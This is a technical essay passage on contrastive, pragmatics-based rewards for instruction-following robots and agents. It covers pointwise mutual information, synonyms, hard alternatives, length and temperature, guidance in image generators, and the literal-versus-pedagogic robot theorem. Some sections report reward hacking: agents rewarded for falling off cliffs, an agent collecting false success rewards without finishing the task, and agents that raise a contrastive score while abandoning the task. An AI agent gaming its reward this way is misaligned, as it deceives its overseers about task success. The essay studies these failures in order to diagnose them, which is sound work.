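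P(i | τ, list) ∝ p(gᵢ | τ) × the priors of all the other candidates

Dividing by the product of all K priors, which is the same for every i, leaves p(gᵢ | τ) / p(gᵢ). This is the exponential of the pointwise mutual information, so:

P(i | τ, list) = exp PMI(τ, gᵢ) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(PMI) over the instructions on the list. PMI subtracts the full log prior because a common instruction is also likely to appear as a distractor, so its presence on the list is weaker evidence that it is the true one.

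InfoNCE, a standard training objective, averages the gain over chance in this task. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a short proof that this average can't exceed log K, where K is the length of the list. In the word-association data of Woodrow and Piech, "shove" and "push" have a pointwise mutual information of 7.54. With a list of five, the gain can be at most 1.61, and reaching 7.54 would take a list of at least about 1,900.

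Z is constant within one list, so the instructions are ranked correctly. But we use a reward to compare trajectories, and Z can differ between them. This can change which trajectory scores highest, unless the list contains every possible instruction and all are equally common, in which case Z equals K for every trajectory. Trained scores can also shift by a different amount for each trajectory. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the ideal score as the pointwise mutual information plus an arbitrary function of the input.

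CLIP was trained to match captions to images and images to captions, which in the ideal case removes this freedom. Its score would then already be pointwise mutual information, up to scale and a constant, so subtracting a prior would apply the contrast a second time.

Prompting a language model with a list of alternatives does not guarantee a contrastive score. Woodrow and Piech asked Claude Sonnet 4 to divide probability among five candidates. Its probabilities had a rank correlation with true pointwise mutual information of only 0.22 for word association and 0.13 for emotion labels. Subtracting a separate estimate of the log prior raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.52. The initial correlations were probably low because the prompt asked which label a person would choose from the list, and the model answered literally by estimating p(g | τ).

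A closed list also makes the model give listed answers probability that belongs to unlisted ones. When Woodrow and Piech added an "OTHER" option, the correlation with how often people gave each answer rose from 0.21 to 0.45 for word association. It stayed at 0.80 for contradiction labels, because the list already contained all three possible labels. With the option, an expert's summary of a student was scored as a better match than a generic summary for a program she wrote later in 73.5% of comparisons, against 65.0% with a closed list. A kitchen, where the user can say anything, is more like these open-ended cases than the contradiction labels.

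### Synonyms

Suppose someone adds "grab the red cup" to the kitchen list, and then "lift the red cup". Neither allows the user to express anything new, but both change the pragmatic listener's beliefs at α = 1:

| For "pick up a cup" | τ1: blue cup | τ2: red cup | τ3: red cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| With "grab the red cup" | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| With "lift the red cup" as well | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

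Adding the first synonym lowers the speaker's probability of saying "pick up a cup" for the red cup from 0.40 to 0.25. Without the synonym, the designer would have to raise α from 1 to 2.7 to get the same drop.

Synonyms of g among the alternatives make correct behaviour look ambiguous. When a robot picks up the red cup, the probability that the speaker said "pick up the red cup" falls from 0.60 to 0.38 with one synonym and to 0.27 with two.

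*Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes this problem for language models that answer questions, where different wordings of one answer compete for probability. It corrects for this with pointwise mutual information, using a prior measured after a short neutral prompt. If m equally common wordings split both p(g | τ) and p(g) evenly, score A falls by (1 − λ) log m, which is zero at full weight. But this protects only the score of a single wording. Once the designer normalises over a list, each synonym again takes its own share of the probability, so the list still needs deduplicating.

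Jeung and colleagues built a filter that could do this. It accepts a paraphrase only if three language models all detect no difference in meaning. It accepted 169 of 210 paraphrases, and human annotators objected to only one of those, so it would rarely merge two different instructions. It would leave some duplicates on the list, because it rejected 17 paraphrases that the annotators accepted.

Averaging the scores of merged wordings also reduces noise. In the same study, averaging over five rewordings reduced both contradictory judgements and errors in the models tested. Repeating an identical prompt may help less. When Woodrow and Piech averaged ten runs of one word-association prompt, the correlation with human answers rose only from 0.43 to 0.44.

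### Easy and hard alternatives

Suppose the instruction is "put the red cup in the sink". One robot sets the cup down in the basin, which fits the instruction at 0.9. Another leaves it balanced on the rim, which fits at 0.6. An easy alternative, "water the plants", fits both at 0.01. A hard one, "put the red cup beside the sink", fits the first at 0.3 and the second at 0.6. The literal scores differ by log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. A designer could contrast them by subtracting the alternative's log fit or by taking the logarithm of g's share, which gives these gaps between the two robots:

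| Alternative | Subtracting log fits | Log of g's share |
|---|---|---|
| "Water the plants" | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| "Put the red cup beside the sink" | 1.10 | 0.41 |

With the easy alternative, subtraction leaves the literal gap unchanged, while using the share nearly eliminates it because both robots' shares are close to the maximum. With both alternatives on the list, the hard one almost entirely determines the share, and the gap stays at 0.41. If the designer averages the alternatives' log fits before subtracting, the easy one weakens the effect of the hard one, and the gap is 0.75.

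Hard alternatives can also cancel misleading evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the summed log-probability of the instruction given the video worked less well as a reward than asking whether the robot had completed the task. They suspect that a model gives "apple" a high probability in "peel the apple" whenever an apple is in view. Comparing the instruction with "wash the apple" should remove much of that effect, while comparing it with "open the drawer" would not.

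Near-misses also matter when training a reward model. *RoboReward* (2026) creates them by cutting successful videos short and by pairing videos with instructions they don't satisfy. Leaving out the shortened videos raised the model's error on a broad robot benchmark from 0.845 to 1.075.

However, the score's link with pointwise mutual information depends on drawing the alternatives at random from the prior, so choosing hard ones breaks it. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that without independent draws, InfoNCE is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. The score still can't exceed log K, because that limit follows from the division alone. But a score of 1.0 against hard alternatives doesn't measure the same thing as a score of 1.0 against random ones.

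### Wrong answers as alternatives

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) applies a contrast with hard alternatives to mathematical reasoning. For a question q, a reasoning step s, the correct answer A and M wrong answers A′, the reward is:

r = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − average over A′ of [log p(A′ | q, s) − log p(A′ | q)]

Each bracket is the pointwise mutual information between the step and an answer, so a good step must raise the correct answer's probability more than the wrong answers' probabilities. The researchers used four wrong answers (M = 4), which makes K = 5 with the correct answer included. They sampled the wrong answers from the model. When it kept answering correctly, they made some up by changing an operator or a sign.

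The researchers averaged log-probabilities over each answer's tokens and rewards over four wordings of the prompt. The raw rewards ranged from about −3 to 3, which is possible because they are not divided by a total. The researchers then subtracted the median, divided by the median absolute deviation and mapped the result to the range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the deviation removes any overall multiplier, so doubling every raw reward would not change the final rewards, but the balance between the two parts still affects them.

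They trained a small model on these labels to judge reasoning steps, and compared it with one trained on Monte Carlo labels, which measure how often eight sampled continuations of a step reach the right answer. The contrastive labels took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens to produce. The model trained on them scored 34.6 at finding the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 27.7 for the model trained on Monte Carlo labels. When the models picked the best of eight solutions to competition problems, their accuracy was 48.2% and 45.4%, respectively.

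The reward needed the contrast with wrong answers. On a measure of how well the model ranks correct steps above incorrect ones, where chance is 0.5, the reward scored 0.419 with only the correct-answer part, 0.725 with only the wrong-answer part and 0.765 with both. The number of wrong answers, M, mattered much less, as results for M = 1, 2 and 4 were within a few points of each other. M = 1 gave the best maths accuracy. The researchers suggest that averaging over more answers mixes easier ones with the hardest, which is the same dilution as in the sink example.

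I would not use M = 4 for instructions. The maths problems have one correct answer, so every alternative is false and the reward can safely penalise a step for supporting it. With nested instructions, the same reward could penalise correct behaviour. Maths answers are also short and have few synonyms. The researchers used the trained model only to judge and select finished solutions, so they did not test what an agent would do to maximise the reward.

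### Length and temperature

Suppose each token of an instruction is 1.28 times as likely after the right trajectory as after a wrong one, a gap of 0.25 in log-probability. The summed gap is 1.0 for a four-token instruction and 3.0 for a twelve-token one, while the average gap is 0.25 for both. At α = 1, the odds in favour of the right trajectory for the twelve-token instruction are 20 to 1 with the sum but only 1.3 to 1 with the average. The average would need α = 12 to give the same odds as the sum.

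Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out the same effect when the reward is the log-probability of a reference answer. Longer answers produce larger rewards, so averaging changes how much each example counts in training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes training on pairs of better and worse responses by averaging over tokens and multiplying the difference by 5. For two 50-token responses, this equals multiplying the difference between sums by 0.1.

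The average also depends on length when all the evidence comes from one word. If only "red" separates two trajectories and it contributes 2.0, the sum is 2.0 at any length, but the average is 0.50 for four tokens and 0.17 for twelve. A polite, wordy user would then get a weaker contrast than a terse one. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) averages for a different reason, to reduce the advantage that short candidates have when a model chooses between two answers.

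In models like CLIP, the temperature plays the same role as α. Baumli and colleagues rewarded their phone agents using a softmax, which divides each match score by the temperature before exponentiating, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling α. Suppose a screen matches the right goal at 0.30 and the only alternative at 0.25. The right goal's share is 0.51 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.01.

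The lead that the right goal needs to earn the reward depends on how many goals are on the list. If all the other goals match equally badly and the threshold is 0.5, the right goal must lead them by the temperature times log(K − 1), where K is the number of goals. One task set had ten common apps and another added fifty more. At a temperature of 0.01, the required lead is 0.022 with ten goals and almost twice that, 0.041, with sixty.

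Baumli and colleagues drew their negative goals at random from the task set and kept them fixed throughout training, so that the same screen always earned the same reward. They varied the threshold to trade off missed successes against false successes, but the paper gives the temperature and threshold as symbols, without values, so readers can't reproduce the strength of the contrast.

### Comparing strengths across tasks

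To compare a value of α between a kitchen task and a phone task, a designer first needs to merge synonyms, then use the same number of alternatives in both, chosen in the same way. Adding log K to the log share sets chance at zero for every list, but the maximum still varies with the list's size, so lists of equal size are better. The designer also needs to treat length the same way in both tasks.

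The remaining difference is the spread of the scores. Liang and colleagues score every video in a set against every instruction. A table of these scores shows which instructions compete and by how much. A designer can use such a table to measure how much the gap between g and its closest alternative varies across trajectories. If the standard deviation of that gap is 0.5 in the kitchen and 2.0 on the phone, α = 4 in the kitchen is roughly comparable to α = 1 on the phone.

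The designer should measure this spread once, on a fixed set of good and bad trajectories. Rescaling each training batch separately would be risky because when every trajectory in a batch is equally good, the only spread is noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as large as a real difference.

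## What does an over-pragmatic reward look like?

A reward is over-pragmatic when its contrast is strong enough to produce behaviour the user would object to. The agent may avoid things the instruction permits, exaggerate its movements to show which goal it has, or move away from the other goals without reaching its own. It may also optimize for random errors in very small probabilities.

### Avoiding the red cup

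For "pick up a cup", even a weak contrast favours the blue cup, so a robot standing between two equally close cups will always take the blue one. A stronger contrast makes the robot willing to travel farther for it. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the pragmatic listener's belief, and each extra metre of travel reduces the reward by 0.5. Before travel is counted, the blue cup's reward is higher than the red cup's by 0.92 at α = 1 and by 1.80 at α = 4. The robot would therefore keep the user waiting while it travels up to 1.8 extra metres to avoid the red cup at α = 1, and up to 3.6 metres at α = 4.

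A designer can test for this by scoring two trajectories that both carry out the instruction, then deleting one alternative and scoring them again. Without "pick up the red cup", the beliefs at α = 1 become 0.44 for the blue cup, 0.44 for the red cup and 0.11 for the sink. The preference for blue disappears, so it came from the deleted alternative, while the sink still scores low. The designer should merge synonyms first, because they add to the same penalty.

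This test shows where a preference comes from, but not whether it is wrong. To find that out, the designer has to ask the people who gave the instruction whether they would have minded the lower-scoring trajectory. Often they would, because speakers often mean the narrower reading.

### Dropping an inference that fails

*When Contextual Inference Fails* describes a Minecraft game in which an architect told a builder to add another block to a row, without naming a colour. The builder used the same colour as the last block, and the architect corrected him. People spontaneously infer that the colour should stay the same, usually sensibly, so a reward that scored every colour equally would be too literal for many speakers. But a speaker can cancel this inference, like any other implied meaning.

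The study tested whether GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would stop making the inference when it kept failing. The models built block structures from the written instructions of two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out either the colour or the number of blocks. Copying the missing detail from the previous structure was always right for Pia's incomplete instructions, but right for only 4 of Lisa's 12. The models saw the intended structure after every attempt, so they could learn how the speakers differed.

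Even with Lisa, every model chose the pragmatic reading at least 70% of the time, but with less confidence. On a four-point scale, GPT rated its confidence in its answers to incomplete instructions 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini 0.28 points lower and Claude 0.1 points lower. Ratings for complete instructions stayed high for both speakers, so GPT and Gemini at least partly separated what Lisa said from what she seemed to imply. Gemini's mistrust of Lisa also carried over to Pia when Pia came second.

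In another version, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. Asking and then building correctly therefore earned 5 points, so guessing was worthwhile only with a better than 75% chance of being right. The best strategy was never to ask Pia and to ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions. No model came close:

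| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

People did adjust how often they asked questions. The 40 participants who asked any did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% of trials with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

The models in this study followed instructions rather than scoring trajectories, and newer models may adapt better. But a reward model usually gets no feedback about what the user meant, so if it misinterprets an instruction, it will penalise the agent for the same permitted behaviour throughout training.

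### Signalling instead of working

A contrastive reward is higher when the agent's behaviour makes its goal easy to identify, so the agent may put effort into being easy to read. Robot designers sometimes want this. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, planned movements that let a person watching a robot work out early which object it was reaching for. They modelled the observer's belief in a goal G, after the robot has moved from its start S to a position Q, as:

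P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)) · P(G)

V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given position. The score leaves out the cost of the path so far because it is the same for every goal, so the score does not penalise detours. The planner maximised the average belief in the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

When two objects stand side by side, a robot reaching for the right-hand one swings out to the right to make its goal clear. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that this exaggeration can grow without limit, because under their cost function, which is based on squared speed, moving further from the other object always raises the score a little more. When they put an obstacle in the scene, the planner moved the path closer to the obstacle to make the goal clearer.

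They dealt with this by capping the path's cost at a value β, and then tested how high the cap should be. In an online experiment with 297 usable responses, people watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they felt sure of its goal. Paths with β of 20 or more were significantly easier to read than the direct path, and average readability peaked at β = 40.

In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were less confident in their predictions at β = 320 than at β = 40, and believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal. The planner's legibility score could only improve as the cap rose, so beyond some point the score increased while people understood the robot less well. The value of 40 applies to that scene and cost function, but a designer could find a limit for another robot in the same way.

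Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, rewarded agents for making their goals easy to infer. A simulated robot arm moved three blocks to reach one of 35 goals. After each success, the agent used its own policy to infer the goal from its trajectory and got a bonus of 1 if the inference was correct. Suppose the red and green blocks are together and the goal is to put the blue block next to the green one. Moving the blue block over leaves it unclear whether it was meant to be next to the red block or the green one. An agent trained with the bonus would move the green block to the blue one instead.

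When two goals were easy to confuse, agents trained with the bonus gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary agents. A second agent given 100 demonstrations per goal reached 62.7% of its goals when its teacher was trained with the bonus, and 50.2% when its teacher was an ordinary agent. The teachers trained with the bonus did not abandon the task to signal their goal, probably because they received the bonus only after reaching it. The size of the bonus reportedly did not affect performance. The evaluation covered whether agents reached and recognised goals, but not how much extra movement the signalling took. A user who wanted the green block left where it was would also object to the agent moving it.

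Unlike these agents, most household robots are supposed to fetch the cup, not communicate. A designer can measure how much a robot is signalling by removing the other cup from the counter and its instruction from the list, then running the robot again. If the path becomes straighter and shorter, the difference is how far the robot went out of its way to signal. A robot can also make itself understood without exaggerating. In Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, a simulated car always drove optimally for its own objective, and the researchers chose traffic situations in which that driving revealed its priorities.

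### Getting away from the alternatives

A ratio rises when its denominator falls faster than its numerator. An agent can therefore improve a contrastive score while doing worse at its task. Suppose the instruction is "put the red cup in the sink" and the only alternative is "put the red cup beside the sink". One robot puts the cup in the basin, and another carries it out of the kitchen. A model might score them like this:

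| | Cup in the basin | Cup carried out of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of "in the sink" | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Fit of "beside the sink" | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 4 | 20 |
| Share of "in the sink" | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The second robot did neither task, yet it scores higher on both the ratio and the share. Its literal fit to the instruction is 40 times lower than the first robot's, but its fit to the alternative is 200 times lower. Changing α does not fix the ranking, because both ratios are raised to the same power. Reducing the weight on the alternative can fix it. If the score is the log fit of the instruction minus λ times the log fit of the alternative, the first robot, which used the basin, scores higher whenever λ is below 0.70.

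The list also lacks an option for doing neither task, as did Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model. If we add one with a fit of 0.05 to the first trajectory and 0.97 to the second, the shares become 0.76 and 0.02, so the first trajectory correctly scores higher.

Designers can look for this problem by recording the literal and contrastive scores separately during training. A contrastive score that keeps rising while the literal one falls is a warning sign. Designers can also score useless trajectories, such as standing still or leaving the room, and check that none scores higher than an ordinary successful one.

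### Noise in very small probabilities

Suppose two robots both put the cup in the basin, with a literal fit of 0.80 each. The alternative is "water the plants", and the model gives it a fit of one in a million for the first robot and one in a billion for the second. Both values mean that the alternative doesn't describe what the robot did, and the difference between them is probably noise. But if the designer subtracts the alternative's log fit at full weight, the second robot gets 6.9 more reward than the first. Raising the literal fit from 0.1 to 0.8 would add only 2.1.

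Using the instruction's share as the reward avoids the problem here, because both shares are almost exactly 1. But if the reward is the logarithm of the share, the problem returns when the trajectory hardly fits the instruction. A robot that fails completely could then gain 6.9 in reward by raising its fit from one in a billion to one in a million. For the same reason, giving the prior full weight favours rare texts.

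Training makes the noise matter more because the agent repeats whatever scored well. Suppose 100 trajectories are equally good and the errors in their log ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring one will be about 2.5 too high on average, which is more than the real gap of 1.70 between the blue cup and the sink at full prior weight.

A simple test is to replace every probability below 0.001 with 0.001 and rank the trajectories again. If the order changes much, the reward depends on differences that the model probably can't measure. Paraphrasing the instruction, as Jeung and colleagues did, is another way to check how large the noise is.

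### What image generators show

Researchers have studied a similar contrast much more closely in image generation. A diffusion model makes an image by removing random noise in many small steps. With classifier-free guidance, it works out each step both with and without the user's prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two. If we write τ for the image and g for the prompt, the intended distribution is:

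p(τ) · [p(τ | g) / p(τ)]^γ

The bracket is the exponential of pointwise mutual information, and γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1, the model simply follows the prompt. Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives score B, which subtracts the trajectory's prior with weight λ = 1 − 1/γ. So λ is 0.5 at γ = 2 and 0.9 at γ = 10, and it approaches full weight (λ = 1) as γ grows. Raising γ also concentrates the model on the highest-scoring images.

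In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), generated images matched the overall distribution of real ones best at γ = 1.1 or 1.3 (λ of about 0.1 to 0.2), depending on the dataset. A measure that favours clear, recognisable images was highest at γ of 5 or more (λ of 0.8 or above). When guidance is too strong, colours become oversaturated and unrealistic artefacts appear (Song and Lai, 2025, *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*).

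*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance does not sample from the intended distribution. In one example, each of two classes covers its own range of numbers, and the ranges do not overlap. Every point in a range certainly belongs to its class, so the intended distribution is the same at any strength above 1. Guidance nevertheless pushes samples towards the end of the range furthest from the other class. The paper also constructs cases in which small errors in the model's estimates, combined with strong guidance, push samples out of the range.

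The drift in that example comes from applying guidance at every noise level, so it does not carry over to an agent that gets one score for a finished trajectory. But when classes overlap, the ratio itself can cause a similar drift. Take two equally common classes that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 and −1. A typical member of the first class, at 1, has a pointwise mutual information of 0.57 with its class. A point at 5 has 0.69, so it scores higher at full weight (λ = 1), although the class produces such points about 3,000 times less often. The typical point scores higher at any λ below 0.98, so in this case even a small literal component is enough to correct the ranking.

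Whether drift can occur depends on where the alternatives lie. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) shows that, with many classes, guidance pushes samples to the edge only for classes on the outside of the group. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same pattern in movement. When the goal was in the middle of several others, the most legible path was the direct one, because any exaggeration pointed towards a neighbouring goal.

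Strong guidance can also settle details that the prompt left open. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which an image generator split its output almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, one version became more common, but the other never disappeared, and the paper's theory also predicts a limit to the collapse. The result resembles a robot that always chooses the blue cup, but the cause is different because the generator was not given a list of alternative prompts.

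Researchers have also used guidance to steer behaviour directly. *DynaGuide* (2025) reports earlier findings that strong guidance made robot trajectories less smooth or even incoherent. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025), Frans, Park and colleagues guided simulated agents towards goals by amplifying the ratio between the agents' action probabilities with and without the goal. Compared with no amplification, a strength of 3 raised the average success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it slightly on 3. In a giant maze, the rate rose from 4% to 30%. But when the team applied guidance at two levels of planning, success in a large maze fell from 75% to 57%.

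The goals in these tasks were target states, not sentences, but the experiments suggest that a fairly strong contrast can help an agent when the ratio comes from demonstrations of real behaviour. The comparison with guidance works best for the prior weight. It is of little use for α or recursion depth, because guidance contrasts a prompt with everything the model might produce, not with other things the user could have said. Guidance also steers only a model that already imitates its training data, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning can search for strange trajectories that score well.

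### Agents trained on a subtracted reward

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained game-playing agents on a reward based on mutual information. The agent gets a reward the first time its match with the instruction passes a high threshold. The designers then subtract the share of time steps at which the previous version of the agent passed the threshold for that instruction, so frequent successes earn less. The table shows average game scores with one of their two reward models:

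| Reward | Minigrid | Montezuma | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.40 |
| Threshold only | 31.2 | 0.137 | 10.7 |
| Threshold and subtraction | 37.5 | 0.162 | 7.95 |

The subtraction helped in two games and hurt in Crafter, a survival game. The second reward model showed the same pattern. Huang, Liu and colleagues attribute the harm in Crafter to the nature of its tasks. One possible reason is that the subtracted term lowers the reward whenever an instruction passes often, whether because the model is too generous or because the agent is good at following it.

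They compared agents with and without the subtraction but did not vary its strength. Baumli and colleagues, whose agents showed no reward hacking on a contrastive score, varied the size of the reward model and the wording of its prompts. The kneeling-robot study came closest to testing strength, but its baseline was a neutral description, not another instruction. None of these studies varied the strength of a contrast between instructions while training agents, so they can't show at what point the contrast becomes too strong.

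### Remedies and what they cost

A designer can prevent some of these failures without giving up the contrast. For the robot that carried the cup out of the kitchen, three changes to the reward give:

| Reward | Cup in the basin | Cup carried out of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Full contrast | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Contrast, only if the literal fit is at least 0.5 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Log literal fit plus contrast, capped at 1 | 0.78 | −2.91 |
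| Contrast with λ = 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.46 |

The second row uses a floor on the literal score. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used a strict version, giving their bonus only for successes. A floor doesn't help the thirsty user, because both cups pass it. It can also backfire if failures get a reward of 0, because a trajectory that passes the floor but fits an alternative better has a negative contrast, and the agent would get more reward by failing. Failures therefore need a lower reward than the worst trajectory that passes.

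Thresholds also make rewards rarer, which slows learning. In Montezuma, where rewards are already scarce, the threshold alone slightly lowered the score. Huang, Liu and colleagues raised the score with threshold and subtraction from 0.162 to 0.267 by adding a bonus for exploring new situations.

Clipping limits how much the contrast can add or remove. A cap of zero is especially useful because it lets the contrast lower a reward but never raise it. For "pick up a cup", full pointwise mutual information is 1.10 for the blue cup, 0.18 for the red cup and −0.61 for the sink. With a cap of zero, the two cups tie and the sink keeps its penalty, as the thirsty user wants. The agent also gains nothing from signalling once its instruction fits as well as the alternatives do.

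But the cap also removes useful distinctions. In the earlier example of a cup in the basin and a cup balanced on the rim, the contrast with "put the red cup beside the sink" favoured the basin by 1.10. With a cap of zero, both contrasts become 0, and only the literal gap of 0.41 separates the two placements. Setting a minimum value for tiny probabilities is a simpler form of clipping. It removes the 6.9-point difference between the two robots that did the same thing, but it also ignores any real differences below the minimum.

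Lowering λ is the simplest change, and it weakens all four problems. It also weakens the penalty for putting the cup in the sink and gives the literal score's errors more influence, which can be serious. In Montezuma, agents trained on plain similarity scores received rewards for falling off cliffs. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often signaled success before a simulated robot had finished fitting a nut. The agent learned to collect these false rewards and never completed the task.

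## Is it safer to be too literal or too pragmatic?

Designers often have to set the strength of the contrast without knowing whether users choose their words to rule out alternatives. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that when a robot is learning what a person wants, wrongly taking the person literally is at least as good as wrongly assuming that the person meant to rule out alternatives. This is a reason to be wary of contrast, but the theorem doesn't show how much the two results differ, and it doesn't cover an agent that trains against a score.

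### Four pairings and a short proof

Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a person to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes each route equally often, because she is only pursuing her own objective. A pedagogic human always walks on the grass, to teach the robot that it is allowed.

The robot starts with a belief of 1/2 that grass is allowed, then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, lowers its belief to 1/3, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes she is pedagogic, lowers it to 0. The pedagogic robot reasons about the actions she didn't take the way a pragmatic listener reasons about things left unsaid. If the human is actually literal, the pedagogic robot has become certain without good reason, and if she is pedagogic, the literal robot has learned less than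 it could have.

Call the literal human and robot H₀ and R₀, and the pedagogic ones H₁ and R₁. U is a payoff that human and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference or the reward it goes on to earn. The four pairings always rank as follows:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
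- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. The same proof works for any two neighbouring levels of recursion.

The premise about the human requires only that her attempts to teach a literal robot don't make things worse, so she can still be irrational in many ways. The premise about the robot is much stronger. It requires that no other robot policy do better with that human, so a robot that responds perfectly to a slightly wrong model of her doesn't meet it.

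### The size of the gaps

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply that a literal robot can leave its user powerless. In their example, a human and a robot are building a shape from blocks, and each has one block left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Only the human knows which shape she wants.

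If she places her block at the side, a literal robot assumes she would always do this if she wanted the first shape, and half the time if she wanted the second. If its prior probability for the first shape is b, its posterior is 2b / (1 + b). When b is below 1/3, the posterior is below 1/2, so the robot builds the second shape whatever she does. A pragmatic robot (their name for the pedagogic one) treats a side block as a signal for the first shape and a top block as a signal for the second, so she can get either shape without extra effort.

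Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the pragmatic robot easier to correct, no matter how accurate its model of the human is. But a literal human who wants the second shape doesn't know the signal, so half the time she places her block at the side and the robot builds the wrong shape.

We can work out the average payoffs from their scoring, which gives +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one. This assumes that people want the first shape as often as the robot believes:

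| Belief in the first shape | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Share of pedagogic humans at which the robots tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 14% |

Every row is consistent with the theorem, and the literal robot always has the better worst case. But at a belief of 0.3, the pragmatic robot is better on average if at least one in seven humans is pedagogic. A designer who cares about the average therefore needs to know how common each kind of user is and how serious each mistake is, neither of which the theorem provides.

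### When people tried to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier study. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or deduct 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. These teachers often visited several safe colours and looped over them.

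The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the non-teaching group than the literal robot did with the teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with the teachers, though not significantly, and the theorem predicts the opposite order. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot won, so the prediction failed because of how real teachers departed from the model. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also report an advantage for pragmatic learners, but their teachers, like their learners, were trained agents.

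One departure was that some people in the teaching group didn't seem to be teaching. The pedagogic model described 70.0% of the group better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that proportion of pedagogic teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each action comes from the pedagogic policy with some probability and from the literal policy otherwise. An equal mixture fitted the teaching group best. Adding just 1% of either policy to the other made the fit far better, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some things people do. However, assuming the mixture did not make a pedagogic robot more accurate on the real demonstrations.

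Variation between teachers explains only part of the result. It lowered the simulated pedagogic robot's performance by about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead of the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to these. The experiment used one type of grid and one pedagogic model, so we can't tell from it how general that advantage is.

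### Predicting words and inferring goals

It seems odd that a better model of the teachers didn't help the robot. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen, which we can restate with cups. Nine users each want either the blue cup or the red one:

| | Says "the blue cup" | Says "a cup" | Says "the red cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants blue (3 users) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants red (6 users) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

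Two models both give "the blue cup" a probability of 2/3 and "a cup" 1/3 for users who want blue. For users who want red, the first model gives "a cup" 1/3, which matches the data exactly, while the second gives it 2/3.

The predictive likelihood is the probability a model assigns to all nine instructions given the goals. It is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ = 0.0033 for the first model and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008 for the second, so the first model's likelihood is four times as high.

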